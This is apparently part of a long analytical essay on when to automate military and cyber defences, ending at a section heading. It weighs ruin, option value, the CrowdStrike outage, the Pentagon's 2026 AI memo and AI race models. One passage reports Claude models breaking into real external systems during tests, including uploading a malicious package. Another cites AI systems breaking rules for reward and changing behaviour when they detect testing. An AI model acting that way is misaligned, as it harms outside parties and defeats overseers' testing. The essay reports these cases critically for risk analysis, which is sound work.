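Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that ruin is different in kind from a large loss. A gambler who loses half a fortune may win it back, but one who loses everything can't keep playing. Taleb and colleagues measure harm as destruction added up over the time it lasts. On this measure, destruction that lasts forever is infinite harm, and multiplying it by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected harm that no finite benefit can offset. They would therefore use cost–benefit analysis only for recoverable harm and rule out any action that risks ruin.

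Their other argument does not need infinite harm. A small risk that someone takes again and again becomes a large one. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic fault is p, the chance of at least one in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

At the Table 1 break-even point of 0.27% a year, the chance of at least one fault is about 2.7% over a decade, 24% over a century and 93% over a thousand years. Keeping the risk over a century to 1% would require a yearly p of about 0.01%. If the fault would end the defender's existence, a decision that looks reasonable each year can therefore be unreasonable as a permanent policy. The break-even calculation assumes that the defender survives the fault and continues to save money from automation, unless the figure of 10,000 already includes the value of the lost future.

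Taleb and colleagues go further and say that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable. This is too strong, because the chance of ruin approaches 100% only if the yearly risk does not fall quickly enough. If the defender started at 0.27% a year and halved the risk every ten years, the chance of ever suffering the fault would be about 5%, which is still serious but far from certain.

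The claim of infinite harm is also hard to accept for most automated defences. Taleb and colleagues confine their principle to harm that is irreversible and could spread across the whole system, such as human extinction. They don't apply it to nuclear power because they consider its potential harm comparatively limited. By that standard, a firewall that shuts down a hospital is a matter for ordinary risk management, however terrible the result. The principle is more likely to apply to an automatic nuclear launch.

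For cases that do qualify, they recommend changing the available actions so that ruin is no longer possible. They also note that barriers in natural systems can stop a shock from spreading. Limited automation can work in this way if its bounds cap the total damage.

### Defeat as ruin

A defender may answer that losing a war can also be permanent. A rule against ruin then excludes both options, as the strong precautionary principle did in Table 2.

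A defender who cares only about survival should compare the chances of ruin with and without automation over many years, and either option can turn out safer. Suppose a fast attack that destroys the state has a yearly chance of 0.5% under human approval, and full automation would stop it but has a 0.27% yearly chance of a ruinous fault. Over a century, the chance of ruin is 39% with human approval and 24% with full automation. If the yearly chance of the attack were only 0.1%, the chance of ruin over a century with human approval would be about 10%, and keeping people in charge would be safer.

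Much depends on whose ruin counts. Taleb and colleagues are concerned with the ruin of humanity as a whole, which a nuclear war started by a faulty machine might cause but the conquest of one country would not. Someone who accepts their principle could therefore object to automated launch even if it made the country that adopted it more likely to survive.

A government also cannot treat every possible ruin as worth preventing at any price. Pindyck imagines a society that faces twelve catastrophes and would spend 10% of its income to prevent any one of them if it were the only danger. Spending that much on all twelve would take 120% of its income. The society has to spend less on each, so it has to compare how likely and how bad they are.

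### Very small probabilities

If losses have no upper limit, a tiny probability of catastrophe can determine the decision. Nordhaus considers an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. If η is above 1 and there is no floor, the utility function in Weitzman's model implies that humanity should pay, whether the chance of impact is one in ten billion or one in 10^1,000,000.

The same problem would let anyone control a decision about automation. A critic could say the system has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a loss of 10^15. That would add 1,000 to its expected loss in Table 1, more than enough to rule it out, and no test could show the critic was wrong. A supporter could then make a similar claim about the attack.

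A limit on losses prevents this. If no fault can cause a loss of more than a million, a fault with a yearly chance below about 0.0027% cannot make full automation worse than human approval at q = 0.3. Millner reports a more general result by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky. If utility has a limit, then for any two options that expected utility ranks one above the other, there is a probability below which no event can reverse the ranking.

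Chichilnisky saw this as a defect. In work published in 2000, she proposed three axioms for choices that involve catastrophes:

- The ranking of options must be sensitive to rare events, however small their probability.
- It must also be sensitive to frequent events.
- It must be continuous and linear, so that small changes in outcomes do not make it jump and it combines outcomes by weighted addition.

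Expected utility with a limit fails the first axiom. A rule based only on extreme cases would fail the second. The rules that satisfy all three axioms add an expected value to a separate term that responds to catastrophes however improbable they are.

A four-state table can only imitate such a rule. Suppose the defender gives a weight of 99% to the expected loss in Table 1 and 1% to the worst loss. At q = 0.3 and p = 0.1%, the scores are about 31 for human approval, 17 for limited automation and 113 for full automation. If p fell to one in a billion, full automation would still score about 103. The worst-loss term does not shrink as the machine becomes safer, so beyond a certain point making it safer barely lowers the score. The axioms do not determine the weight on the worst loss, and in this case any weight above about 0.1% rules out full automation.

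The defect that Chichilnisky identified is also less serious than it sounds. Under expected value, a catastrophe with a 0.1% or even 0.01% chance can still change the decision if the loss is large enough. The only catastrophes that don't affect the choice are those too unlikely to close the gap between the options, which seems reasonable for a defender with a sensible limit on losses.

### How each rule responds to a fatter tail

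| Rule | Fat tail on the fault only | Fat tails on the fault and the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Tolerates a lower and lower p, and rejects full automation at any p once α is 1 or less | Cannot rank the two extreme options if both means are infinite |
| Maximin | Picks human approval in both tables, as before | Cannot rank the two extreme options, since neither has a worst loss |
| Minimax regret | Keeps human approval in Table 1 and switches to it in Table 2 | Cannot rank the two extreme options, since both regrets are unlimited |
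| Robust decision-making | Full automation fails in more futures as α falls | Both extreme options fail any limit on expected loss if both means are infinite |

These entries assume that losses have no upper limit. Maximin does not depend on α, because a Pareto distribution has no largest loss even when its tail is fairly thin. Minimax regret ranked full automation first by only a narrow margin in Table 2, so a slightly worse fault would reverse its choice.

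A defender who can give only a range for α could use a rule proposed by Farber, which averages the expected losses under the best and worst plausible models, using Hurwicz's weight for pessimism. With p = 0.1% and q = 0.3, full automation in Table 1 has an expected loss of 13 if α is 1.5 and about 40 if it is 1.1. Equal weights give about 26, so the rule favours limited automation, which has a loss of about 14. But if the defender regards α = 1 as plausible, full automation has an infinite score at any weight above zero on the worst model, so the result depends entirely on which models the defender counts as plausible.

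In robust decision-making, an analyst can treat α as another uncertain quantity. Full automation still keeps expected loss within a limit of 60 in 6 of the 12 futures for Table 1 when α is 1.1, but in none when α is 1 or less.

The defender could instead limit the chance of a loss above some large threshold, since that chance is finite at every α. At p = 0.1%, the yearly chance that a fault causes a loss above 100,000 is about 1 in 164,000 if α is 1.5, 1 in 42,000 if it is 1.1, and 1 in 7,700 if it is 0.6. The defender can compare these figures with the chance that an attack causes a loss that large. Such a limit ignores how far a loss exceeds the threshold, so a defender would need at least one more limit for a much larger loss.

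## Irreversible losses and the value of waiting

In a loss table, a loss of 300 counts the same whether the defender can repair the damage within a week or can never repair it. Reversibility is one of the criteria in the NCSC's framework for automating network defence, but the word can mean either that the defender can withdraw an action or that the defender can restore what the action changed.

Whether an action can be undone is often different from whether its damage can be undone. A system that cuts a hospital ward off the network can reconnect it in seconds, but a patient who missed treatment in the meantime may never recover. Wiping an infected server is final, yet a company with a full backup may lose only an afternoon's work. Nobody can undo the launch of a nuclear missile or the damage it causes.

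Automating a defence is usually reversible, because the owner can switch the system off. But a catastrophic fault may do permanent damage before anyone does so.

### Option value

Waiting has value when a choice might cause a permanent loss and the chooser will soon know more. Arrow and Fisher developed this idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), after noting that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain outcomes as certain. Claude Henry, another economist, reached a similar result in the same year. An OECD text on cost–benefit analysis calls this benefit "quasi-option value" and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Some writers shorten the name to "option value".

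Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains it with a piece of land that a planner can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent. The planner learns how valuable each use will be only when the second period begins. Someone who develops the land at once is committed, while someone who preserves it can choose again with better information. In terms of losses,

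option value = min E[L₂(d, θ)] − E[min L₂(d, θ)],

where θ is the unknown fact, d is the choice in the second period, L₂ is the loss in that period, and each minimum runs over d. The first term is the smallest expected loss for a planner who must fix d before learning θ. The second is the expected loss for a planner who learns θ and then chooses. The difference is never negative, because a planner can always ignore what they learn, and it doesn't depend on any aversion to risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost–benefit analysts, himself included, replaced uncertain future benefits with their averages and so left option value out.

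### Deploy now, wait or never deploy

Take Table 1 over two years, with q at 0.3 in each year. There is a 0.5% chance in total that the automated system has a catastrophic defect. A defective system does its damage in its first year of use, before anyone can switch it off. Meanwhile, engineers can run a test that reveals any defect after one year without putting the system into service. The defender can choose between three plans:

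- **Deploy full automation now.** The defect adds 0.5% × 10,000 = 50 to the expected loss, and attacks on a sound system add about 3 a year. The total is about 56.
- **Never deploy it.** Attacks under human approval cost 30 a year, or 60 in total.
- **Wait a year, then decide.** The first year costs 30. The system then almost certainly passes the test, and the second year costs about 3. The total is about 33.

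A year without automation adds 27 to the defender's losses but avoids an expected loss of 50, so waiting a year is better than deploying now by 23. An analyst who compares only deploying now with never deploying would overlook this option and deploy now.

The comparison also gives the wrong answer at many other values of p. Waiting is the best plan whenever the total chance of a defect is above about 0.27%. If waiting were not an option, the analyst would deploy now at any p up to about 0.54% and never deploy at any higher p.

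The option value is 27 by the formula above. A defender who had to fix the second year's choice in advance would keep human approval and lose 30, compared with about 3 after seeing the test. Pindyck and the economist Avinash Dixit instead measure the gain from being allowed to postpone, which is 56 − 33 = 23. Fisher argued that the two measures are equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes them, describing the quasi-option value as the value of learning for someone who has already held back. The two measures differ by 4 here because, if no test were coming, the loss from deploying now would be 4 less than the loss from never deploying.

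The example assumes a free and perfect test. If the test caught only half of defects, the expected loss from waiting would be about 58, slightly more than from deploying now. Waiting is worthwhile only if the test catches at least 54% of defects.

The defender also doesn't have to rely on human approval while waiting. Using limited automation during the test year and then choosing between the two extremes leads to a loss of about 18. Using limited automation for both years leads to a loss of only 28.

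### Defeat is irreversible too

In Fisher's model, land that the planner leaves alone this year will still be there next year, but a defender who waits may be defeated before then. Suppose a fast attack in the first year would defeat a defender who still relied on human approval, causing a loss of 8,000 instead of 100. The expected loss from waiting is then about 2,400, while the expected loss from deploying now is still 56. The test would provide the same information as before, but there is a 30% chance that the defender would lose the war before seeing the result.

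At q = 0.3, waiting becomes the worse plan once an attack during the wait would cost more than about 176. If the attack would cost 8,000, waiting is better only if the chance of an attack that year is below about 0.6%. An adversary who hears that the defender will automate next year also has a reason to attack this year.

Sunstein bases his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle on option value. If a harm may be irreversible and knowledge is likely to improve, a government should be willing to pay a premium to keep its options open. He points out that every loss is irreversible in the trivial sense that nobody can get back the time, so the principle has to concern losses that are serious as well as permanent. He also accepts that a precaution can itself be irreversible, as when an industry cannot recover the money it spends on cleaner plants.

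In the two-year example, if an attack during the wait causes a loss of 100, the premium is 27 and removes an expected loss of 50. If the attack causes a loss of 8,000, the premium is about 2,400 for the same benefit. The principle therefore supports waiting only in the first case. The defender needs at least rough values for p and q to apply it.

### Learning does not always favour caution

It seems natural that someone who expects to learn more next year should commit to less this year. Epstein (1980) proved this for all-or-nothing choices in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. If waiting is best when the defender expects a weak test, it is also best when the defender expects a more informative one. In Epstein's sense, one test is more informative than another if anyone using it would do at least as well as with the other.

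When the choice is how much to do, the effect of expecting better information is harder to predict. In one of Epstein's examples, a planner decides how much farmland to pave over for highways, and always paves less when better information is on the way. But in another, a person divides their wealth among spending in three periods, and the return on savings carried into the last period is uncertain. Spending is the irreversible act because it reduces what the person can do later.

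News about the return will arrive before the person decides how much to save for the last period. This makes savings more useful, which is a reason to save more now, but it also makes the future look better for any given amount of savings, which is a reason to spend more now. The prospect of news leads the person to save more if relative risk aversion is below 1 and less if it is above 1. The person therefore saves less at a value of 2, the figure used earlier to illustrate Weitzman's model. A ministry deciding how much of its budget to reserve for next year's systems could be in a similar position.

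Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that such exceptions are rarer than the literature suggests. Other economists had published conditions they believed necessary for learning to favour flexibility. Narain and colleagues show that these conditions are only sufficient, so a case that doesn't meet them may still follow the usual pattern. They consider the true exceptions "somewhat special" and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the pattern does fail when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

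For automated defence, this debate matters less than the assumption in Epstein's models that information arrives by itself as time passes. A defender may be able to learn some things about a system only by using it. If so, the defender cannot learn them by waiting, and waiting has no option value.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that looks for signs of attack on customers' computers. The company sends Falcon new detection rules several times a day to keep up with new methods of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent rules aimed at a technique that attackers had recently begun to use, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024). Windows machines that received the rules began to crash.

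CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch between two parts of the software. The definition for this type of rule listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it. One of the July rules required a specific value, so the program read past the end of its data and crashed the whole operating system. The tool that checks rules before release missed the problem because it was also designed for 21 inputs.

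The defect had been on customers' machines for almost five months by then. CrowdStrike had issued four rules of the same type in March and April without trouble, and it cites their success as one reason it trusted the July release. But none of the four could have triggered the defect, so those months of normal operation were no evidence that the defect was absent.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes (CrowdStrike, *Remediation and Guidance Hub*, 2024), which protected machines that had not yet downloaded it. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update had already affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices.

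CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little more than an hour, but the repairs took ten days. Some of the crashed machines could download the corrected file after a restart. Others crashed again before they could, and people had to repair them by hand, which on encrypted machines could require a recovery key. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July, and about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July.

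Other effects were beyond repair. Airlines cancelled 3,000 flights, hospitals cancelled operations, and emergency call centres suffered disruption, as reported in PYMNTS's *Trending*.

### Staged deployment

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, but it did not stage the release of its detection rules. New versions of the program went first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

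After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing new rules in stages. A new rule now goes first to a small "canary" group and then to a series of wider groups, or "rings". Between rings, the company collects data on the rule's effect on machines and withdraws it if there is a problem. CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec* reports that the company also tests the rules as it would test program code.

Suppose the canary group had contained 0.1% of the machines that crashed in July. The faulty rule caused crashes soon after it arrived, so the company would probably have noticed the problem after about 8,500 crashes instead of 8.5 million.

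Waiting also delays protection. If CrowdStrike held each rule for 78 minutes at each of three early stages, most customers would receive it almost four hours late. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024) reports that after the outage the company was still releasing 10 to 12 content updates a day. At that rate, most machines would always be missing roughly the two latest updates. Customers can now choose to wait even longer, but TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates* reports that a company executive warned Congress that they would then lack the newest threat intelligence. A four-hour delay may matter little against an intruder who spends weeks inside a network, but the Slammer worm spread across the internet in less than ten minutes.

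For the defender in the two-year example, deploying in stages can lead to a much smaller loss than waiting. A one-month trial at 1% of sites, followed by full deployment if no fault appears, results in a loss of about 9, compared with 33 for waiting a year and 56 for deploying everywhere at once. If an attack during the trial would cause a loss of 8,000, staging is better than immediate deployment only if the trial ends within about a week.

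These figures assume that a defect would appear quickly at a few sites and that the damage would stay there. The July defect would have met both conditions. A defect that appears only under heavy attack, or only when every site is running the system, would go undetected in the trial and then affect every site.

### How the decision rules treat irreversibility

None of the main rules gives a loss extra weight for being permanent. Irreversibility affects their advice only if the analyst lists plans that unfold over time, such as waiting a year and then deciding. With the three plans from the two-year example and a perfect test, the rules give these results:

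| Rule | Attack during the wait costs 100 | Attack during the wait costs 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, "now" against "never" only | Deploy now | Deploy now |
| Expected value, all three plans | Wait | Deploy now |
| Maximin | Tie between waiting and never deploying | Tie between waiting and never deploying |
| Minimax regret | Wait | Wait |
| Robust decision-making | Wait | Deploy now |

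An expected-value calculation needs no special term for irreversibility if the analyst includes the option to wait and test. Maximin ranks waiting and never deploying equally, because the worst case for both is a defective system and an attack in each year. The defender can break the tie by checking for dominance, since waiting never leads to a larger loss than never deploying and sometimes leads to a smaller one.

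The largest regret from waiting is 90 if an attack in the first year causes a loss of 100, and 7,990 if it causes a loss of 8,000. The largest regret from deploying now is 10,000 in both cases. Waiting is therefore the minimax-regret choice, even with a 30% chance of defeat.

The robust decision-making test uses the same 12 combinations of p and q as the earlier test, except that p now covers both years. A plan passes if its expected loss over the two years is no more than 120. If an attack during the wait causes a loss of 100, waiting passes in all 12 combinations, deploying now in 9, and never deploying in 8. If the attack causes a loss of 8,000, deploying now still passes in 9, but waiting and never deploying pass in none.

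Maximin and minimax regret are also very sensitive to the quality of the test. If the test could miss even one defect in a million, a defender who waited and then deployed might still lose 10,000. Both rules would then recommend never deploying, although expected value would hardly change.

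## The argument that falling behind is the greater risk

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, sent senior military leaders an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). In it he calls military AI a race and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its owners want. Hegseth therefore ranks being too slow as a greater danger than a fault in one's own system, the two dangers in the loss tables.

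The memo's public text gives no probability or size for either risk and no rule for comparing them. The word "outweigh" suggests expected value. But Hegseth also tells officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war", which comes close to setting q at 1 whatever the evidence. In Table 1, even a defender who is certain of a fast attack should automate fully only if p is below about 0.3%. The memo has a classified annex, so officials may have unpublished estimates.

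The claim also covers very different uses of AI. The seven lead projects include agents for office work and an "Agent Network" to support battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". An agent that misreads an instruction may waste an afternoon in office work but kill people in targeting. Falling behind could easily be the greater risk for one use but not the other.

Hegseth's memo mainly changes the pace of adoption and the checks on it. The department is to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and a monthly board may waive requirements that are not set by law. The memo does not order anyone to remove human approval from weapons.

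The Department of the Navy has since made the same trade-off, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The department's strategy measures progress by "mean time to effect", the time from capturing new data to a military response or adaptation. The Navy wants AI agents on warships to keep working when the enemy cuts communications. An "AI War Council" would approve in advance wartime changes to the deployment rules.

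Abou-Elias and Hartung object in *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* that the Pentagon judges success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability. This is mostly fair. Hegseth also asks for measures of "mission impact", but he wants the monthly reports on the lead projects to focus on deployment speed and cycle time. ARI worries more about timing, because Congress will find it harder to add human oversight once a programme has suppliers, users and a doctrine built around it.

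Hegseth states the ranking without arguing for it, so anyone who wants to assess it has to supply the argument. A plausible version has four premises:

1. The faster side wins.
2. Failures of imperfectly aligned systems will be tolerable, and their owners can correct them.
3. Adversaries will act in the same way whether or not the United States slows down.
4. There is no middle option between full speed and falling behind.

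If all four are true, slowing down costs a great deal and gains very little.

### Does the faster side win?

A military can be quick to adopt new tools, learn from them, or respond to an attack. The memo is mostly about adoption and learning, but a fast attack tests response time. A force could install every new model within a month and still require a person to approve each shot.

Even ARI accepts that whichever side decides and acts faster has a structural advantage. The Decoder reports that a Navy program cut one submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. In the 2026 war with Iran, AI reportedly let American forces strike targets faster than human planners alone could have sustained.

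The evidence from computer networks is mixed. Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. The NCSC said good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen.

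If that holds for fast attacks too, it weakens the case for automation. Suppose good practice stops nine in ten fast attacks, so q in Table 1 falls from 0.3 to 0.03. Human approval then has an expected loss of 3, slightly less than that of limited automation at any p. Full automation is better than human approval only if p is below about 0.03%, a tenth of the earlier break-even probability.

But the NCSC could count only the attacks it had seen, so its record would not include the best methods a state was saving for a war. The finding is a good reason to fix ordinary security first, but it gives less support to the idea that response time will never matter.

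Abou-Elias and Hartung add historical cases in which the more advanced side gained less than it expected. The US Army hoped that electronic sensors would transform the war in Vietnam, but the Viet Cong found simple countermeasures. In the 1991 Gulf War, officials and contractors claimed that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target. Government auditors found that the coalition had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target it destroyed. These cases count against the idea that better technology settles a long war, but they are less relevant to an attack that does its damage in minutes.

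### Can the owner correct a failure in time?

Hegseth wants the military to gather feedback within days and to update its systems faster than an enemy can adapt. ARI's paper gives an example of this working. Project Maven, the Pentagon's system for recognising objects in images, had been trained mainly on pictures taken in Afghanistan, and it performed badly when the military used it to follow refugees in Ukraine after Russia invaded. The failure was easy to see and people knew how to repair it, so the military added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data.

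The Patriot accidents of 2003 show how a safeguard added after one accident can fail to prevent another. After a battery shot down a British Tornado, the US Army ordered crews to keep launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone took a deliberate step. In the second accident, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically.

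AI companies had their own failures in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal the behaviour.

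These incidents partly support the premise, because none was a catastrophe and the company could investigate them. Estimating p from four cases would also require the number of tests and some idea of how closely the tests resemble military use. But the incidents show that human error and a model's recklessness can together defeat the bounds on a system, and limited automation depends on those bounds.

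*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites reports on other incidents that year as evidence that AI systems sometimes knowingly break rules to get reward. It adds that the most advanced systems can often tell when people are testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour. This makes a clean test result weaker evidence that p is low.

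Rapid updates have a similar drawback. They fix known faults sooner but leave the military with less evidence about unknown ones. A military that replaces its model every three months never has more than about 90 days of experience with the current one. After 90 days without a catastrophic fault, it can be 95% confident only that the daily chance of one is below about 3.3%, roughly ten times the bound from 1,000 fault-free days. Experience with the previous model is some guide to the next, but nobody knows how much.

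Evidence from current wars is thin. ARI cites documented targeting errors in the operations against Iran and says it remains unclear whether analysts had the capacity to check the AI's recommendations. It does not say how many of the errors came from the AI. An engineer may be able to fix the software after such an error but cannot undo the deaths.

The premise is most plausible for small, frequent failures, because the owner can learn from them. ARI warns that machine-learning systems can give confident wrong answers in unfamiliar conditions, with no sign that anything has changed. If so, the owner may not discover a catastrophic fault until it has caused the loss.

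### Adversaries who react

Except for a brief check on deterrence, the calculations so far held q fixed, as if the adversary would attack with the same probability whatever the defender built. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two rational players, each side's fear depending on the other's, could end up in a war that neither wanted.

Schelling (1980) models this as a game in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Each side chooses whether to attack. Peace is worth 1 to each side. A surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim, and if both attack at once, each gets 0. Each side also has a probability P of attacking when it should not, because its leaders are irrational or because someone launches the force by mistake. Both sides know P and h.

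A side that attacks can expect (1 − P)h. One that waits can expect (1 − P) − Ph. Waiting is therefore better if

P < 1 − h.

With h at 0.5, both sides wait as long as each side's P is below 50%, and the only remaining danger is P itself. If either side's P is even slightly above 50%, both attack. The game therefore doesn't produce the multiplying fears that Schelling had set out to find.

A defender who automates can bring P closer to this threshold in two ways. If the new system might launch an attack by mistake, the rival faces a higher P. If the technology also makes a surprise attack more rewarding, h rises and the threshold falls. At h = 0.9, peace fails once P passes 10%.

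Schelling also showed that a side can gain by being visibly less able to surprise its opponent. Suppose h is 0.5 and the rival has a 60% chance of attacking by mistake. The more reliable side then prefers to strike first. The rival knows this and strikes too, so both get 0. If the more reliable side could not achieve surprise, it would wait, the rival would have no need to pre-empt it, and both would do better. Being faster therefore makes a side worse off in this case. Schelling even suggested paying to improve an enemy's warning system.

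The game assumes that people calculate. Schelling contrasts it with a "nervousness" model, in which each side becomes somewhat more likely to shoot as it grows more afraid. In that model, each side's fear does increase the other's. Two automated defences that raised their alert levels in response to each other could behave the same way, even if the leaders on both sides were calm.

### Races in which both sides can lose

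*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

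Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

s = µ / (en),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

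| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the danger. So does a larger µ, which makes skill matter more than risk-taking. Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger, because a weak team gambles to catch up and a leader with a close rival cuts back on safety to stay ahead.

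The best argument for racing and the best argument against it both come from the case with two teams, maximum enmity and no information. Each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5 and wins half the time, for an average payoff of 0.25. If both chose full safety, each would still win half the time, and its average payoff would double to 0.5. But a team that chose full safety alone would be making a mistake, because it would win only one race in eight and its average payoff would fall to 0.125.

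Teams in that model cannot wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead models two states that learn about a technology over time and decide in each period whether to deploy it or hold off. A more capable version gives a state a better chance of winning but also raises the chance of a disaster that harms both. The paper assumes that each state would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster.

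The danger depends on how hostile the states are to each other and how far apart they are in capability. If hostility is moderate or the trailing state is far behind, that state uses a risky version only if it catches up. If hostility is high and the trailing state is close behind, it cuts corners, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. So a narrow American lead over a very hostile rival could be more dangerous than parity.

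Stafford and colleagues also find that better alignment can lead a military to take more risk. Suppose a navy fields a cautious version of a system with a 5% chance of disaster because the most powerful version has a 20% chance. If engineers reduce the 20% to 12%, the navy may switch to the powerful version, raising its risk from 5% to 12%. Past a certain point, further improvements lower the total risk.

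Neither model covers leaders who would rather risk annihilation than lose. Both also describe a single decisive prize, which fits an all-powerful AI better than a firewall or an air-defence battery.

### Evidence that rivals respond

Several years before Hegseth's memo, Scharre ranked the risks in the opposite order in Foreign Affairs (2019). Scharre argued that the real danger for each country is that the perception of a race will lead everyone to rush unsafe AI into use. Rendall and colleagues make a similar argument about China. They do not think China is clearly racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but warn that it may start if it believes the United States is racing.

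The Decoder describes a Georgetown University analysis of thousands of procurement requests from the Chinese military. The requests cover AI for unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking and finding targets. Both accounts can be right, since a state can buy military AI steadily without racing towards superintelligence. China's current purchases therefore look less dependent on American choices than its decisions about the most powerful future systems.

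Some argue that the danger of misalignment is itself a reason to race. Rendall and colleagues discuss Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that a healthy lead would give the United States time to spend on safety. They reply that this argument holds only if the government would use the time that way, and they see little sign that it would.

Fear of losing a nuclear deterrent may produce a stronger reaction. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) that states are most likely to accept risky automation when they doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. If American AI became better at finding missiles, a weaker nuclear power might automate its launch decisions.

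Smaller wars may add to the pressure. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) note that 61 conflicts involving states were active in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. Such wars let states test AI weapons and show rivals what the weapons can do, which probably speeds up military competition. A country at war may also field a less aligned system if a safer one is slower. Kempkey and colleagues call the link to loss of control over AI the most speculative part of their work and do not quantify it.

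Faults in a rival's systems can hurt the defender too, as Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, argues in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). Other countries soon copy a new technology, often with lower safety standards, so pursuing superiority tends to increase the risk of accidents. A stronger military may deter attacks, but Danzig notes that deterrence "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence". He has not concluded that the Pentagon should slow down, and complained in an interview for ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that it still needed "to get out of bed" on AI.

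The loss tables can include Danzig's point. Suppose the rival automates fully if the defender does, and the rival's system has a yearly chance r of a fault that causes the defender a loss of 10,000. At q = 0.3 and p = 0.1%, full automation in Table 1 then has an expected loss of 13 + 10,000r, compared with 30 for human approval and about 13.7 for limited automation. If r is 0.2%, full automation has an expected loss of 33, the highest of the three. But if the rival would have automated anyway, the extra 20 applies to every option, and full automation is still the best by a small margin.

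In Table 2, this reaction matters much less. With the same p and q, the expected loss is about 11 under full automation and 2,400 under human approval. Even if the rival's fault caused the defender a loss of 8,000, r would have to reach about 30% before human approval became the better choice. The premise that rivals do not react is therefore essential when a fast attack is serious but survivable, and much less important when it would be ruinous and is fairly likely.

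### An opponent and a machine

Using maximin means planning as if an opponent chose the outcome, which suits a real adversary better than a software fault. It fits best in a zero-sum contest, where one side gains exactly what the other loses, because an adversary who can see the defence then gains most from the action that does the defender the most harm.

The difference shows up in what the defender should do. Suppose an adversary can either launch a fast attack or feed the defender's system false data that sets off the fault. With the losses from Table 1, the contest is:

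| Defender's option | Fast attack | False data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human approval | 100 | 0 |
| Limited automation | 40 | 300 |
| Full automation | 10 | 10,000 |

If the defender always keeps human approval, the adversary attacks and the loss is 100. If the defender uses limited automation on a random 28% of days and human approval on the rest, the average loss is about 83 whatever the adversary does. No mixture that includes full automation does better. Randomising works because the adversary cannot tell which system it will meet. Randomising would not help against a fault that strikes with a fixed probability, because the fault does not depend on what the defender is expected to do.

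Few real conflicts are zero-sum. An accidental nuclear war would be a disaster for both sides, so a sensible adversary would not set off a fault that might start one. Minimax fits a contest between a hacker and a network fairly well, but it is a poor fit for a nuclear confrontation or a race to build powerful AI, because the adversary also wants to avoid the worst outcome.

### Is there a middle option?

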